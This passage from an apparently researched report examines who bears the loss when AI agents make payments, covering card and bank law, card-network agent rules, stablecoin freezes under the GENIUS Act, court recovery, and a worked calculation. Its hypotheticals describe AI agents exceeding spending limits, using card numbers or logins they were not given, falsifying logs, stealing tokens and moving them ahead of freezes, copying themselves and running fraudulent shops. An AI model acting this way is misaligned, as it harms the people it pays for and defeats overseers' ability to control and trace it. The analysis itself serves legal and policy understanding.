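Regulation Z treats a payment as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority is the permission the principal gave. Implied authority covers what reasonably goes with that permission. Apparent authority exists when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission, even if it does not.

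CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* leaves it to state law to decide whether someone had authority to use a card, but it makes a cardholder liable when a person she gave the card to exceeds the authority she granted, until she notifies the issuer. Dana's $300 limit would therefore probably not protect her. If a stranger with no authority had ordered the cloud computing online using only her card details, she would not owe even the usual $50.

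A cardholder can create apparent authority by accident, as a case involving a human employee shows. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc*, reported by FindLaw, an accounting manager had American Express add her to her employer's card account without the employer's knowledge. From August 2001 to May 2002, she charged about $133,000 in personal purchases and paid the bills with company checks. American Express sent the company ten monthly statements that listed her as a cardholder.

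The trial court held that the company had created apparent authority by failing to read the statements, as another federal appeals court had found in a similar case. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed, holding that the company's repeated payments after receiving the statements led American Express to believe that the company approved the charges, and that silence alone would not have. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide how many payments were needed to create that belief.

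An AI agent that makes purchases and pays the card bill would be in much the same position as this manager. If it kept paying card bills for cloud computing from Dana's account, her issuer could argue that the payments confirmed the agent's authority. But the appeals court suggested that the result might differ for a cardholder whose bank pays her bill automatically each month, because she could be paying without notice of the charges.

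### If the agent used a business bank account

Suppose instead that Dana's business gave the agent its online banking login, and the agent sent the cloud company $2,000. New York's version of Article 4A (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025) binds the business to the payment if the business authorized the order or is responsible for the agent's actions under agency law.

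Even without such authority, the order binds the business if the bank proves it followed the security procedure they had agreed on, as with the hacked wire described earlier. The bank owes a refund only if the order was neither authorized nor effective under that procedure, according to course materials from the University at Buffalo School of Law (2025), which cite a 2024 federal decision.

The exception to this rule, set out in New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, would rarely help a company whose own agent made the payment, because the company must prove that the order did not come through anyone it had trusted with payments or through its own systems. It could not prove this if the agent had the company's login. The exception also would not apply if the agent had found the login in a company file that nobody meant it to open, because it does not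 cover access obtained from a source the company controls, even if the company was not at fault. A business is therefore worse off than a consumer when an agent takes payment details without permission.

The business can protect itself by telling the bank in advance which payments to accept. The bank must follow the instruction if it is recorded, gives the bank reasonable time to act, and does not conflict with their agreement. If Dana's business had told the bank to pay only three named suppliers, the bank could not rely on the security procedure to justify paying the cloud company. The bank would owe a refund unless agency law bound the business to the payment anyway.

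### Claims that don't depend on authorization

Dana can still complain about what the seller delivered. If the agent had used her credit card to order a $2,000 desk that never arrived, she could dispute the charge whether or not she had wanted a desk. US credit card law also lets a consumer dispute goods or services that she did not accept. But the cloud company supplied exactly what the agent ordered, and the agent used it, so Dana would have to argue that she herself never accepted the service.

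A cardholder's right to raise claims against the card issuer covers only claims that she already has against the seller. The seller may also have a valid contract with her. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a law firm's guide for developers, cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which addresses how software can form contracts on a person's behalf.

A claim against the company that provides the agent may be more promising. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* argues that these claims are the main legal uncertainty, since federal payment law does not settle disputes between users and agent providers. Courts would have to examine what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records remain. If Dana had selected "office supplies" and "$300 maximum" from the provider's menu, she would have a good argument that the provider broke its agreement.

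Her case would be harder if the agent had followed her instructions but made a poor choice about something they didn't cover. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck her bags. The ticket meets every condition she set, but she could say that a usable connection was too obvious to mention.

The provider may also have duties under Regulation E. If it issues its own means of payment, such as a digital wallet, and agrees to make electronic transfers for the consumer, the CFPB treats it as a financial institution that must investigate reported errors. A provider that only uses a card the consumer already had may not have these duties.

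A successful claim would repay Dana at someone else's expense, though the cloud company could close the account and stop the agent from using any remaining computing time.

### New card network measures in 2026

Visa added express provisions on agent payments to its public rules by April 2026, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a comparison of the networks by the law firm FBT Gibbons. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) date the release of Visa's new framework to April 18. The rules require identity verification and a token, which Visa's system issues for the purpose as a substitute for the card number. Goodwin adds that providers must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records of each transaction.

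These duties could stop some purchases before any money moves. If Dana's $300 limit were built into the payment controls, the agent's $2,000 order should fail. But Goodwin describes only obligations for providers and no new right to a refund when an agent exceeds its instructions. It also notes that a customer can still bring a contract claim against a provider that followed the rules.

The required records may also be incomplete. TinyFish's company blog post *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* claims that Visa requires the cardholder's payment instructions and requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days, but that these records do not explain why the agent chose a particular purchase. If that is right, a company could delete a confirmation before Visa's 540-day limit for late-delivery disputes had passed.

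The rules are in force, but banks are still preparing for payments made by AI agents. In March, Visa (2026) launched Agentic Ready in Europe, including the UK. In the first phase, card issuers test agent purchases. The program uses live cards and real merchants, and Visa has since announced a global expansion.

FBT Gibbons found no language about agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. Mastercard has instead introduced products such as Agent Pay and special tokens for agents, along with a framework for merchants that accept them. In a dispute, the parties would have to apply Mastercard's existing rules on stored cards, authentication and chargebacks, none of which directly addresses an agent that exceeded its instructions.

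American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, promising to cover some charges caused by "AI agent error" itself, ABC Money reports. The company says it will offer this protection "in the future" and has not published the full terms. To qualify, the cardholder must have authorized a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the cardholder's authenticated instructions. The cardholder must first try to return the purchase where possible, and the company may reject a claim if the request was subjective, such as asking for the "best" product.

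On October 13, American Express followed this with Intent Intelligence, a framework for recording instructions before a purchase. The customer approves conditions such as the merchant and the maximum price. The system creates an identification number and a token that proves her approval, and the agent uses the token to obtain a payment credential in place of her card number. American Express can compare the purchase with the approved conditions during the payment and in any later dispute. The company told the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 that the framework had no live integrations.

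If the framework works as planned, Dana could approve $300 at a stationery shop, and the system could reject the cloud purchase. But this protection depends on the agent using the framework. If the agent copied Dana's ordinary card number from a file and paid the cloud company directly, there would be no approved instructions to check, and Dana would not meet the conditions for the purchase protection. The framework is therefore better suited to honest mistakes than to an agent trying to get around its limits.

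### When nobody can prove what the principal asked for

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is unsettled. Goodwin considers it clear enough that a customer who gives payment credentials to a human or an AI bears any resulting losses, rather than the bank, unless she gave notice or the bank broke its own security procedure.

Others expect missing evidence to be the central problem in disputes. An April 2026 article on Mondaq, a site that carries legal commentary, describes "misauthorized" purchases, in which the agent, account and card are genuine but the principal rejects the result. The principal, merchant, payment company and agent provider may each have a plausible story and only part of the record. A second article on Mondaq, from October, argues that the party that can reconstruct exactly what happened will be best placed. Its writers advise payment businesses and urge companies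 to review their contracts, records and insurance, so they have some commercial interest in the problem.

For disputes between a principal and a bank, Goodwin's view is better supported. Even a perfect record of Dana's request for $300 of office supplies would show only that the agent exceeded its authority, and she is liable for that under the federal comments. The same record could be decisive in a claim against the provider, or in a future claim under American Express's protection.

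Evidence does matter to the bank when the parties disagree about who made the purchase. The October article distinguishes three cases: a genuine agent that misread its instructions, a genuine agent under a criminal's control, and a criminal's agent posing as a genuine one. Dana would probably bear the loss in the first case and recover the money in the third. In the second, she might or might not recover it. All three may look the same to a merchant. The article also cites a report by Signifyd that AI-driven card testing (criminals trying out stolen card numbers) rose 175 percent in early 2026 compared with a year earlier. Signifyd sells fraud and chargeback protection to merchants, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

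The usual ways of investigating a disputed card payment are not much help here. The CFPB suggests that an issuer compare the purchase with the cardholder's past spending, check where the goods went and look at any signature. But cloud computing has no delivery address, and the agent signs nothing. The most useful evidence would be Dana's instructions and the agent's activity logs, but the provider may hold both and has little reason to volunteer logs that would help Dana sue it. An agent pursuing its own aims might also falsify any logs it can edit.

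If evidence is missing, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. The appeals court in the American Express case noted that US credit card law requires the issuer to prove that the cardholder is liable. Under Article 4A, the burden shifts to the business once the bank shows that it followed the security procedure. Missing logs are therefore likely to hurt a business more than a credit card holder.

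The Consumer Bankers Association, a US bank trade body, also sees problems that need solving. Its report *Agentic AI Payments*, which followed a fall 2025 symposium on consumer protection, includes a section on possible solutions.

### The UK and Europe

Laurence Booth, who heads the UK acquirer Trust Payments, told ABC Money that UK payment and dispute rules largely assume a person is making and authorizing the purchase. He wants banks, card networks and merchants to agree on how to record what a customer asked an agent to buy. His comments are an industry view, and his company would benefit from clearer rules about who pays.

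Under the EU's current payment law, customers often have to confirm online payments through strong customer authentication, for example with a password and a phone. The issuer is then generally responsible for fraud on the card payment. Mekkaoui, of the payments advisory firm Redbridge, points out that this check relies on a person being present. An issuer would also need to know whether an agent had valid permission and stayed within it, which the card networks' existing dispute categories do not cover. She expects the EU's planned payment rules to let banks delegate authentication to other companies and to make those companies liable if it fails. That could give a European customer in Dana's position a clearer party to pursue when authentication went wrong, but it would not necessarily cover an agent that passed the check and then bought the wrong thing.

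## Crypto and stablecoin payments: settlement, freezing and court recovery

If Dana's agent had rented the servers with bitcoin, she would have had no card issuer to dispute the charge with, even if she had not authorized it. Blockchain payments become final within seconds or minutes, and after that only companies and courts can intervene. They can sometimes take money from the holder more directly than a chargeback does, but only if they find the money in time.

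### Bitcoin payments

Bitcoin's miners are computers that compete to add blocks of transactions to the ledger, and one of them succeeds about every ten minutes. A payment has one confirmation when a block includes it, two when another block follows, and so on. If two versions of the ledger exist, the network follows the one that took more computing work to produce.

This rule makes a double-spend attack possible. A dishonest payer can pay a shop, collect the goods, and secretly build a rival version of the blockchain in which the same bitcoin goes back to himself. If his version overtakes the public one, the shop loses the payment.

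Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, calculated the chance of success in 2008. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the computing power, *p* = 1 − *q* everyone else's share, and *z* the number of confirmations the shop waits for. While the honest miners find *z* blocks, the attacker finds λ = *zq*/*p* on average. The number he actually finds, *k*, varies by luck, and Nakamoto modeled it with a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events. An attacker who is *z* − *k* blocks behind has a chance of (*q*/*p*)^(*z*−*k*) of ever drawing level. Adding up the cases gives

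P = 1 − Σ (λ^*k* e^(−λ) / *k*!) × (1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z*−*k*)), for *k* from 0 to *z*.

If the attacker has 10 percent of the computing power and the shop waits for one confirmation, his chance of catching up is about 20.5 percent. There is a 10.5 percent chance that he has already found a block and drawn level. Otherwise he is one block behind and has a one in nine chance of catching up, which adds 9.9 percentage points. After six confirmations, or about an hour, his total chance falls to 0.024 percent, according to Nakamoto's table, which BSV Blockchain reproduces. An attacker with 30 percent of the computing power still has a 17.7 percent chance after five confirmations and a 1 percent chance after 15.

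Ozisik and Levine (2017) derived Nakamoto's formula step by step and checked it against simulated attacks. The simulations showed that the formula is imperfect because it assumes the honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks. If that time can vary, an attacker with 10 percent of the mining power has about a 0.06 percent chance of success after six confirmations, or one in 1,700. This is more than double Nakamoto's figure but still small.

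Bitcoin's finality is called probabilistic because some chance of reversal always remains. This is almost no help to a theft victim, who would need a large share of the world's mining power to reverse the payment and would have to start at once. In 2019, after thieves took about 7,000 bitcoin from the exchange Binance, its chief executive considered asking miners to rewrite the ledger but decided against it.

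### Ethereum and the chains that agents use

Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether, replaced mining with voting in 2022. The voters, called validators, are computers whose owners have locked up ether as a deposit. The network divides time into 12-second slots and 6.4-minute epochs of 32 slots each. When validators holding two-thirds of the deposits have voted for the first block of an epoch, the network marks that block as justified. When they do the same for the first block of the next epoch, the earlier block becomes final, along with everything before it.

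A payment therefore becomes final two epochs after its own epoch ends, which takes between 12.8 and 19.2 minutes in total. This is deterministic finality, because the protocol marks a definite moment when the payment becomes final. Two conflicting versions of the ledger could both become final only if validators with at least a third of the deposits voted for both, and the protocol destroys some or all of the deposits of validators who do so.

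A blockchain's users can still change its ledger by agreeing to change the software. In 2016, an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, and most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the software that let the investors reclaim it. Those who refused kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. Ethereum's developers rejected calls for a similar rescue after hackers robbed the exchange Bybit in 2025.

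Many agent payments use x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for web resources. These payments have run mostly on the blockchains Base and Solana. Base, which the exchange Coinbase operates, adds a block every two seconds and provisionally confirms payments in about a fifth of a second. It then copies its records to Ethereum, so full finality takes roughly as long as Ethereum's. Solana confirms most payments in about a second and, under its original design, finalizes them in about 13 seconds. In 2025, Solana's validators approved a redesign called Alpenglow, which is meant to cut the time to finality to about 150 milliseconds.

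An agent selling data for a few cents will usually accept the early confirmation, since a reversal would cost it little. Even for large sums, full finality takes minutes, while most card payments can be disputed for 120 days.

### What Circle and Tether can do

A stablecoin adds a second layer of control because its issuer runs the token through a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that records how many tokens each holder owns. The two largest dollar stablecoins are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC.

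Their original contracts on Ethereum give the two companies somewhat different powers. Nobody has any of these powers over bitcoin or ether.

| Power | USDC (Circle) | USDT (Tether) |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Yes; the address can neither send nor receive tokens | Yes; the address can receive tokens but not send them |
| Destroy tokens at a blocked address | No direct function; Circle burns tokens it holds itself, but can upgrade the contract | Yes |
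| Create new tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Pause all transfers | Yes | Yes |

If an AI system has stolen 10,000 USDT from Erin and still holds them, Tether can block the address, destroy the tokens and issue 10,000 new ones to Erin. The number of tokens in circulation and the dollars backing them stay the same. The AI system, as the holder, bears the whole loss, and no bank or acquirer pays anything. Issuers sometimes reissue tokens to repay crime victims, according to the rule that two US Treasury agencies proposed in the Federal Register (2026).

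If the AI system has already exchanged 7,000 of the tokens for ether, Tether can take only the other 3,000 from it. Whoever accepted the 7,000 now has them and may be innocent. Tether could still issue 10,000 new tokens to Erin, but it would have to back 7,000 of them with its own money.

The companies also block addresses for different reasons. Circle's published policy allows blocking only when the security of the USDC network is threatened or when the law requires it, such as through an order from a court or another authority with jurisdiction, but its terms of use also let it block addresses that it links to illegal activity. Tether's terms give it considerable discretion, and it often freezes tokens at the request of police, before any court has ruled. Since December 2023, it has also blocked addresses on the US sanctions list under its own policy.

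Some stablecoins have no such controls. Nobody can freeze LUSD, a dollar token backed by ether, or change its contracts. An AI system could swap USDC or USDT for one of these stablecoins, or for ether, if it acted before its tokens were frozen.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) makes these previously optional powers mandatory. To issue payment stablecoins in the United States, a company must have the technology to carry out any "lawful order" and must comply with such orders. It must also be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law.

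A lawful order is a final and valid order, issued under federal law by a court or an authorized federal agency, that requires an issuer to seize, freeze, burn or stop the transfer of its tokens. It must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be subject to review or appeal. An order to freeze 40 listed addresses would probably qualify, but an order to freeze all money held by rogue AI systems probably would not, because the issuer could not tell which addresses it covered. Under the proposed Treasury rule, a seizure warrant would count as a lawful order (Orrick, *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026).

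The definition includes burning tokens, so an issuer whose contract can only block addresses may have to add a burn function or find another way to comply. It does not mention reissuing tokens to a victim, although an order to seize them could be a step toward that.

The proposed rule separates the primary market, in which an issuer deals directly with a customer, from the secondary market, in which tokens pass between other people. Issuers would have to check customers' identities and report suspicious activity only in the primary market. An AI system that took tokens from a victim and spent them with sellers might never become the issuer's customer, so the issuer would have no duty to find out who controlled the address it used.

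Issuers would have to be able to freeze tokens in both markets, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that they would not have to judge for themselves whether a secondary-market transfer was illegal. They would have to act when a law, regulation or court order directed them to. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the agencies see the duty to block and reject transactions as mainly about economic sanctions. The rule would therefore be much more useful against an address on a sanctions list than against one just used to defraud an ordinary customer.

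The immediate change may be small for the largest stablecoins. The major issuers' contracts can already freeze and blacklist addresses, but new companies will have to build these functions (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

The Act also bars exchanges and similar businesses from offering a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer can and will obey lawful orders. This affects USDT because Tether issues it from El Salvador. The Treasury is considering whether platforms should have to check a foreign token's contract for functions that seize, freeze and burn tokens, according to O'Donoghue's *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal*.

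This restriction and the Act's general ban on dealing in unapproved stablecoins both work through the businesses that sell tokens. Congress exempted direct transfers between two individuals acting for themselves and transactions through wallets that let people hold their own tokens. A foreign issuer that ignored US orders could lose access to US exchanges while its tokens kept circulating elsewhere.

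The Act and a final rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, take effect on January 18, 2027. Exchanges have until July 18, 2028 to stop dealing in unapproved stablecoins, although some limits on foreign stablecoins start in January 2027, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The Treasury rule on freezing was still a proposal in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

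This leaves open whether a consumer has a right to a refund for stolen stablecoins. Some commenters asked the OCC to subject issuers to consumer protection laws, including the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the source of the debit card rights described earlier. According to Legal 500's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026), the OCC declined to decide which of these laws apply.

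### Why a freeze is not a chargeback

Unlike a cardholder dealing with a card issuer, Erin has no right to make a stablecoin issuer handle her complaint. She can report the theft, but the issuer decides whether to act on her report or wait for a legal order. Most people buy their tokens from an exchange, so Erin may not be the issuer's customer.

Timing is a bigger problem than it is with cards, because no acquirer is liable for the payment. A freeze doesn't help the victim if the tokens have already moved, so how quickly issuers act matters a great deal. An AI system that monitored its balance and exchanged tokens as soon as they arrived could finish before the victim noticed the theft.

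The issuer could follow the tokens to their next address and block it, but this may harm other people. If the AI system sold the tokens through a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds many people's tokens for trading, they would mix with everyone else's. Blocking the pool's address would freeze all its USDC or USDT, even though only a small part was stolen.

Even after a successful freeze, Erin's 10,000 tokens would stay at the blocked address until the issuer, a court or a government agency decided what to do with them, which could take years. Meanwhile, the issuer would keep the dollars backing the tokens and earn interest on them.

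Stablecoin issuers have much less reason to prevent fraud than acquirers, which may have to cover a seller's chargebacks. Circle and Tether have reputations to protect and regulators to satisfy, but they lose nothing directly when a thief spends their tokens, and they won't owe the victim the stolen money if they react slowly.

But a freeze reaches further than a chargeback in some ways. It can come without notice, has no 120-day limit, and can lock the whole balance of an address, including money from victims who never complained. An AI system that kept its savings in USDC for a year could have them frozen at any time that year.

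The blogger kkonrad argues in *No one is touching ERC-20* that any system for reversing token payments needs a trusted arbiter to judge disputes, and notes that the refund tools Circle has proposed are optional additions that leave plain transfers final.

### What courts can do

A court can order people and companies to make new transfers, but it cannot delete an old one from a blockchain. If Erin's money reaches an account at an exchange, a court can order the exchange to freeze the balance, pay it to Erin, or reveal who opened the account. The exchange can freeze or pay out the money because it holds the keys, and the customer has only a balance on its books.

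An English case from 2019, *AA v Persons Unknown*, shows how this works when the victim does not know the thief. Hackers locked a Canadian company's computers, and its insurer paid a ransom of 109.25 bitcoin, then worth about $950,000. Investigators traced 96 of the bitcoin to an address at the exchange Bitfinex. The judge held that bitcoin was property, ordered the unknown holders and the exchange not to move the traced coins, and ordered Bitfinex to provide information about its customer.

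Getting such an order early is much easier than winning at trial. Fabrizio D'Aloia lost about £2.5 million in USDT and USDC to a fake trading site. In 2022, an English judge let him serve court papers on the unknown fraudsters by sending tokens to their wallets. His claim against Bitkub, a Thai exchange that he believed had received some of the money, failed in 2024. The trial judge accepted that USDT was traceable property, but found that D'Aloia had not proved that his tokens reached the exchange. An AI system that split its receipts among thousands of addresses would make this harder to prove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists opening accounts without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI.

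Governments can also seek to recover tokens without a known defendant. In civil forfeiture, the US government sues the property itself, as in *United States v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT*, a 2025 action over the proceeds of investment scams. This partly answers the concern that victims of an anonymous AI agent would have nobody to sue. But the government must still find the tokens and be able to take control of them, and if it wins, victims usually have to apply to it for a share.

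If the police identify a person behind the scheme, a criminal court can order the offender to pay restitution to the victims. This applies to bitcoin and ether too, because a judge can jail a defendant who disobeys an order to hand over the keys, though a judge has no comparable threat to use against software.

An agent's operator may not always be able to hand over its keys. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between the projects ElizaOS and Oasis that lets developers run agents on a decentralized network, inside hardware that keeps their data secret. If such an agent created its own key and nobody else had a copy, its developer might be unable to obey a court order. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the possible dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but leave it to research to determine how realistic such threats are.

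### When the money reaches an honest recipient

Someone who buys a stolen bicycle normally has to return it to its owner, even if they didn't know it was stolen. US law treats many digital tokens more like cash. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which New York and most other states have adopted, covers "controllable electronic records", a category designed to include bitcoin and similar tokens.

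A person controls such a record if they have the power to enjoy substantially all its benefit and the exclusive powers to prevent others from doing so and to transfer it. They must also be able to show that they hold these powers, for instance with a cryptographic key, according to The Transactional Lawyer's *Chart Based Summary of UCC Art 12* (2022). A "qualifying purchaser" is someone who obtains control in good faith, for value and without notice of another person's property claim. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a qualifying purchaser takes the token free of such claims.

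Suppose an AI system steals one bitcoin from Frank and spends it on computing time from an honest cloud company. The company can keep the bitcoin. Frank still has a claim against whoever is responsible for the theft, but the AI system has already used the computing time, and no court can return it.

Lenders can be qualifying purchasers too. If the AI system instead borrowed dollars against Frank's bitcoin and never repaid the loan, an honest lender could keep the bitcoin, and the AI system would have turned a traceable token into ordinary money.

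A bitcoin payment uses up the old ledger entry and creates a new one, so Frank might argue that the cloud company bought a different record from the one he lost, and that his claim carried over to it. Another provision bars this argument against a qualifying purchaser, whatever legal theory Frank uses, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Uniform Commercial Code*.

The protection also passes to later recipients, because a buyer acquires whatever rights the seller had. If the cloud company gave the bitcoin to its founder, Frank could not reclaim it from her. IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial FlashPoints June 2025* (2025), an Illinois guide for lawyers, finds similar rules for goods, checks and securities, and argues that tokens would have little commercial use if buyers could not take them free of other people's claims. Without such a rule, a shop would have to investigate every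 previous owner before accepting bitcoin, which would be impractical.

An accomplice who knew of the theft would not qualify as an honest buyer, and neither would the same AI system using a second address. Frank could pursue the bitcoin through any number of such transfers, as long as he could trace it and no honest buyer had owned it along the way.

Article 12 determines who has the better claim to a token, but it does not stop a stablecoin issuer from freezing it. If the AI system had paid the cloud company in stolen USDC, Circle could freeze the tokens even if the company owned them free of the victim's claim. In a federal forfeiture case, the company could raise an innocent-owner defense by showing that it paid fair value and had no reasonable cause to suspect the tokens. The company would still bear the delay and legal costs, and the AI system would already have benefited from the theft.

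## Whether reversal takes money away from an AI: arguments and a calculation

Alice can get her $100 back through her issuer, but nobody can reverse the theft of Frank's bitcoin. This difference matters a lot to the victims but may matter little to the thief, because Alice can get her refund whether or not the shop's owner still has her money. How much it matters to the thief depends on what the payee can do with the money before anyone reverses the payment.

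### The argument that cryptocurrency creates new risks

Marino and Juels argue that giving AI agents access to cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that giving them ordinary money does not. They write that if an agent sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address, or steals it from a smart contract, no entity has the power to undo the transfer, whereas banks and card companies can often reverse a payment. They also argue that people generally have to keep ordinary money at a bank or similar institution, which can monitor the account, block a payment or freeze the balance, but a blockchain has no such institution.

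The argument about reversal is strongest for honest mistakes. If Dana's agent types an extra zero and sends a supplier $1,000 by card instead of $100, the supplier probably still has the extra $900 and can return it. With bitcoin, Dana would have to rely on the supplier's goodwill. But if the recipient is an AI system that has already spent the money, the card network can only move the loss to someone else.

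Reversal makes no difference to some of the harms that Marino and Juels describe, whatever the payment rail. They worry, for instance, that an agent could trade cryptocurrency to pay for the computing power it needs for cyberattacks, and that stopping the agent may be nearly impossible. The people it trades with would have no grounds for a reversal, as with unauthorized but honest work. This would be true even if the agent traded ordinary shares through a broker, though the broker could close its account.

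Control also matters more than reversal in their example of a pyramid scheme run by a smart contract. The contract could keep taking money from new victims even after someone shut down the agent that wrote it. A similar scheme that took card payments would stop collecting money once the acquirer closed its merchant account, whether or not anyone recovered the earlier payments.

Marino and Juels accept that their concerns are less serious where stablecoin issuers or exchanges can intervene, where users can roll back a ledger, or where a smart contract has an "escape hatch". They also suggest research into reversible transactions, spending limits and wallets that need a human signature. To win over other blockchain users, they would apply these controls only to AI agents. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that an agent's transactions may be impossible to tell apart from a person's,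 since an agent could avoid the controls by passing as human.

### The reply that a wallet only automates payments

Allen and colleagues argue that a crypto wallet makes an AI agent neither more intelligent nor harder to shut down, because its operator can still switch off the servers it runs on. They call it a misconception that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and "survive" on its own, as some crypto companies claim. The wallet lets the agent pay without a person approving each payment, but conventional financial services can do this too.

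This passage criticizes the industry's marketing and does not name Marino and Juels. Juels is one of the survey's two editors. The criticism still weakens any suggestion that an agent needs cryptocurrency to handle money by itself.

It does not answer the concern about reversal. Elsewhere in the survey, Allen and colleagues write that the operator of a conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent transaction, while a decentralized system has no such operator and its transactions are final by design. They also say that blockchains resist censorship, which makes it hard for anyone to refuse a payment because an AI sent it. The two works therefore largely agree about how the payment systems differ.

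For an agent that had to support itself, the timing of income would matter as well as the amount. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a hypothetical system whose income must cover its running costs, including computing, storage and transaction fees. It could pay some of these bills in cryptocurrency, which several AI services already accept. If such an agent lost card payments to chargebacks four months after receiving them, it could already have paid four months of bills.

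The system could also copy itself, with each copy controlling its own wallet and keeping its own revenue. An acquirer that debited one copy's account would not automatically recover money held by the others. It would have to show that the copies were part of the same scheme, and then find their wallets.

### The case for final payments

In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency, Nakamoto blamed reversible payments for much of the cost of online commerce. Nakamoto argued that banks cannot avoid mediating disputes and that the cost of doing so makes very small payments impractical. For example, if one payment in 1,000 led to a dispute that cost $20 to handle, the average cost would be two cents per payment. That would add 0.02 percent to a $100 purchase but 40 percent to a five-cent one.

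Nakamoto also argued that reversal forces merchants to be wary of customers and ask them for more information than they would otherwise need. Sellers of services that cannot be returned, such as haircuts, have particular reason to want irreversible payments. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) similarly considers instant, irreversible payments suitable for small purchases of data or AI computing, but not for orders that a seller fulfills later.

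Nakamoto's argument about small payments has had a mixed record. Allen and colleagues note that cryptocurrencies lowered transaction costs, yet small payments still did not catch on. They blame the effort of deciding whether each web page is worth a few cents. An AI agent can make these decisions quickly under a policy its owner sets once, so the argument may fit agents better than it fitted people.

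But the questions Nakamoto saw as a nuisance also make it harder for an AI system to buy things anonymously. A company that sells computing for final payment can't lose the money to a chargeback, so it has less reason to ask who the customer is. Marino and Juels expect that some honest suppliers would unknowingly sell computing to a harmful agent.

*The Economics of Payment Finality* (Kahn and Roberds, 2002) explains the wider economic benefits of finality. People often settle a debt by transferring a claim on someone else, such as a bank deposit. This saves them from holding cash, which pays no interest. Finality rules determine when the transfer ends the debt and who bears the loss if someone in a chain of debts fails to pay.

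Suppose a design studio owes a printer $500, and the printer owes a paper mill $500. The studio pays the printer, which uses the money to pay the mill, and both debts are settled. If the studio could reverse its payment four months later, the printer would be short $500. A cautious mill might then want to know about the printer's customers before giving it credit. Final payments make such checks unnecessary. Kahn and Roberds (2001) also find, in a more formal model, that transferable debts have advantages over simple chains of credit.

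Kahn and Roberds describe a trade-off between the benefits of finality and the cost of mistaken or fraudulent transfers. They note that check payments are only tentatively final and one party often bears the risk, while card payments are generally more final and participants tend to share the losses. If AI systems made fraud more common, Kahn and Roberds's reasoning would favor less finality, at least for payments to recipients that nobody had checked.

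A dishonest payee may be able to choose which of these rules applies. Gillette and Walt observe in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems* that the law allocates losses differently for checks, cards, wires and letters of credit, which can confuse users. An AI system running a fraudulent shop could exploit that confusion by asking customers to pay by whichever method is hardest to reverse.

### An illustrative calculation

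This example uses assumed figures to show how reversal affects a fraudulent seller. An AI system runs an online shop that takes *s* = $1,000 a day in card payments for *T* = 60 days and never delivers anything. The processor passes each day's sales on to the shop after a payout delay of *d* days. It also keeps a share *r* of every sale as a rolling reserve, which it holds for a fixed period to cover later chargebacks. Here that period extends well beyond day 60.

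On day 60, every buyer disputes the purchase and the processor stops all payouts. Every dispute succeeds, and the AI system has already moved any money it received. The example ignores fees and treats the processor and acquirer as one company.

By then, the processor has paid out the sales from the first *T* − *d* days, minus the reserve:

Paid out = *s*(1 − *r*)(*T* − *d*)

It still holds the reserve from all 60 days and the rest of the last *d* days' sales:

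Held = *s*[*rT* + (1 − *r*)*d*]

With a two-day delay and a 10 percent reserve, the AI system has received $1,000 × 0.9 × 58 = $52,200, and the processor holds $7,800. With a 30-day delay, the AI system has received $27,000 and the processor holds $33,000. The buyers get $60,000 back in both cases.

The table compares these results with two kinds of final payment. In one, the AI system receives the money immediately. In the other, an escrow holds each payment for 30 days, and buyers can reclaim any money still in escrow on day 60.

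| Arrangement | AI system keeps | Buyers get back | Buyers lose | Acquirer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, two-day payout delay | $52,200 | $60,000 | $0 | $52,200 |
| Card, 30-day payout delay | $27,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $27,000 |
| Immediate final settlement | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | No acquirer |
| Final settlement after 30 days in escrow | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | No acquirer |

With the two-day delay, the AI system keeps 87 percent of what it would get from immediate final settlement. The chargebacks let the buyers recover everything instead of nothing, but they cost the AI system only $7,800. Extending the delay to 30 days costs it another $25,200 without changing the buyers' refunds.

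An AI system can also end up with less money from final payments than from reversible ones. It keeps $30,000 under the escrow arrangement but $52,200 under the card arrangement with fast payouts. But the buyers are worse off with escrow, because those who paid in the first 30 days get nothing back.

Most US merchants already received their money within about a day in 2013, so a fraudulent shop that passed as an ordinary one would probably be closer to the two-day case.

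### How timing changes the result

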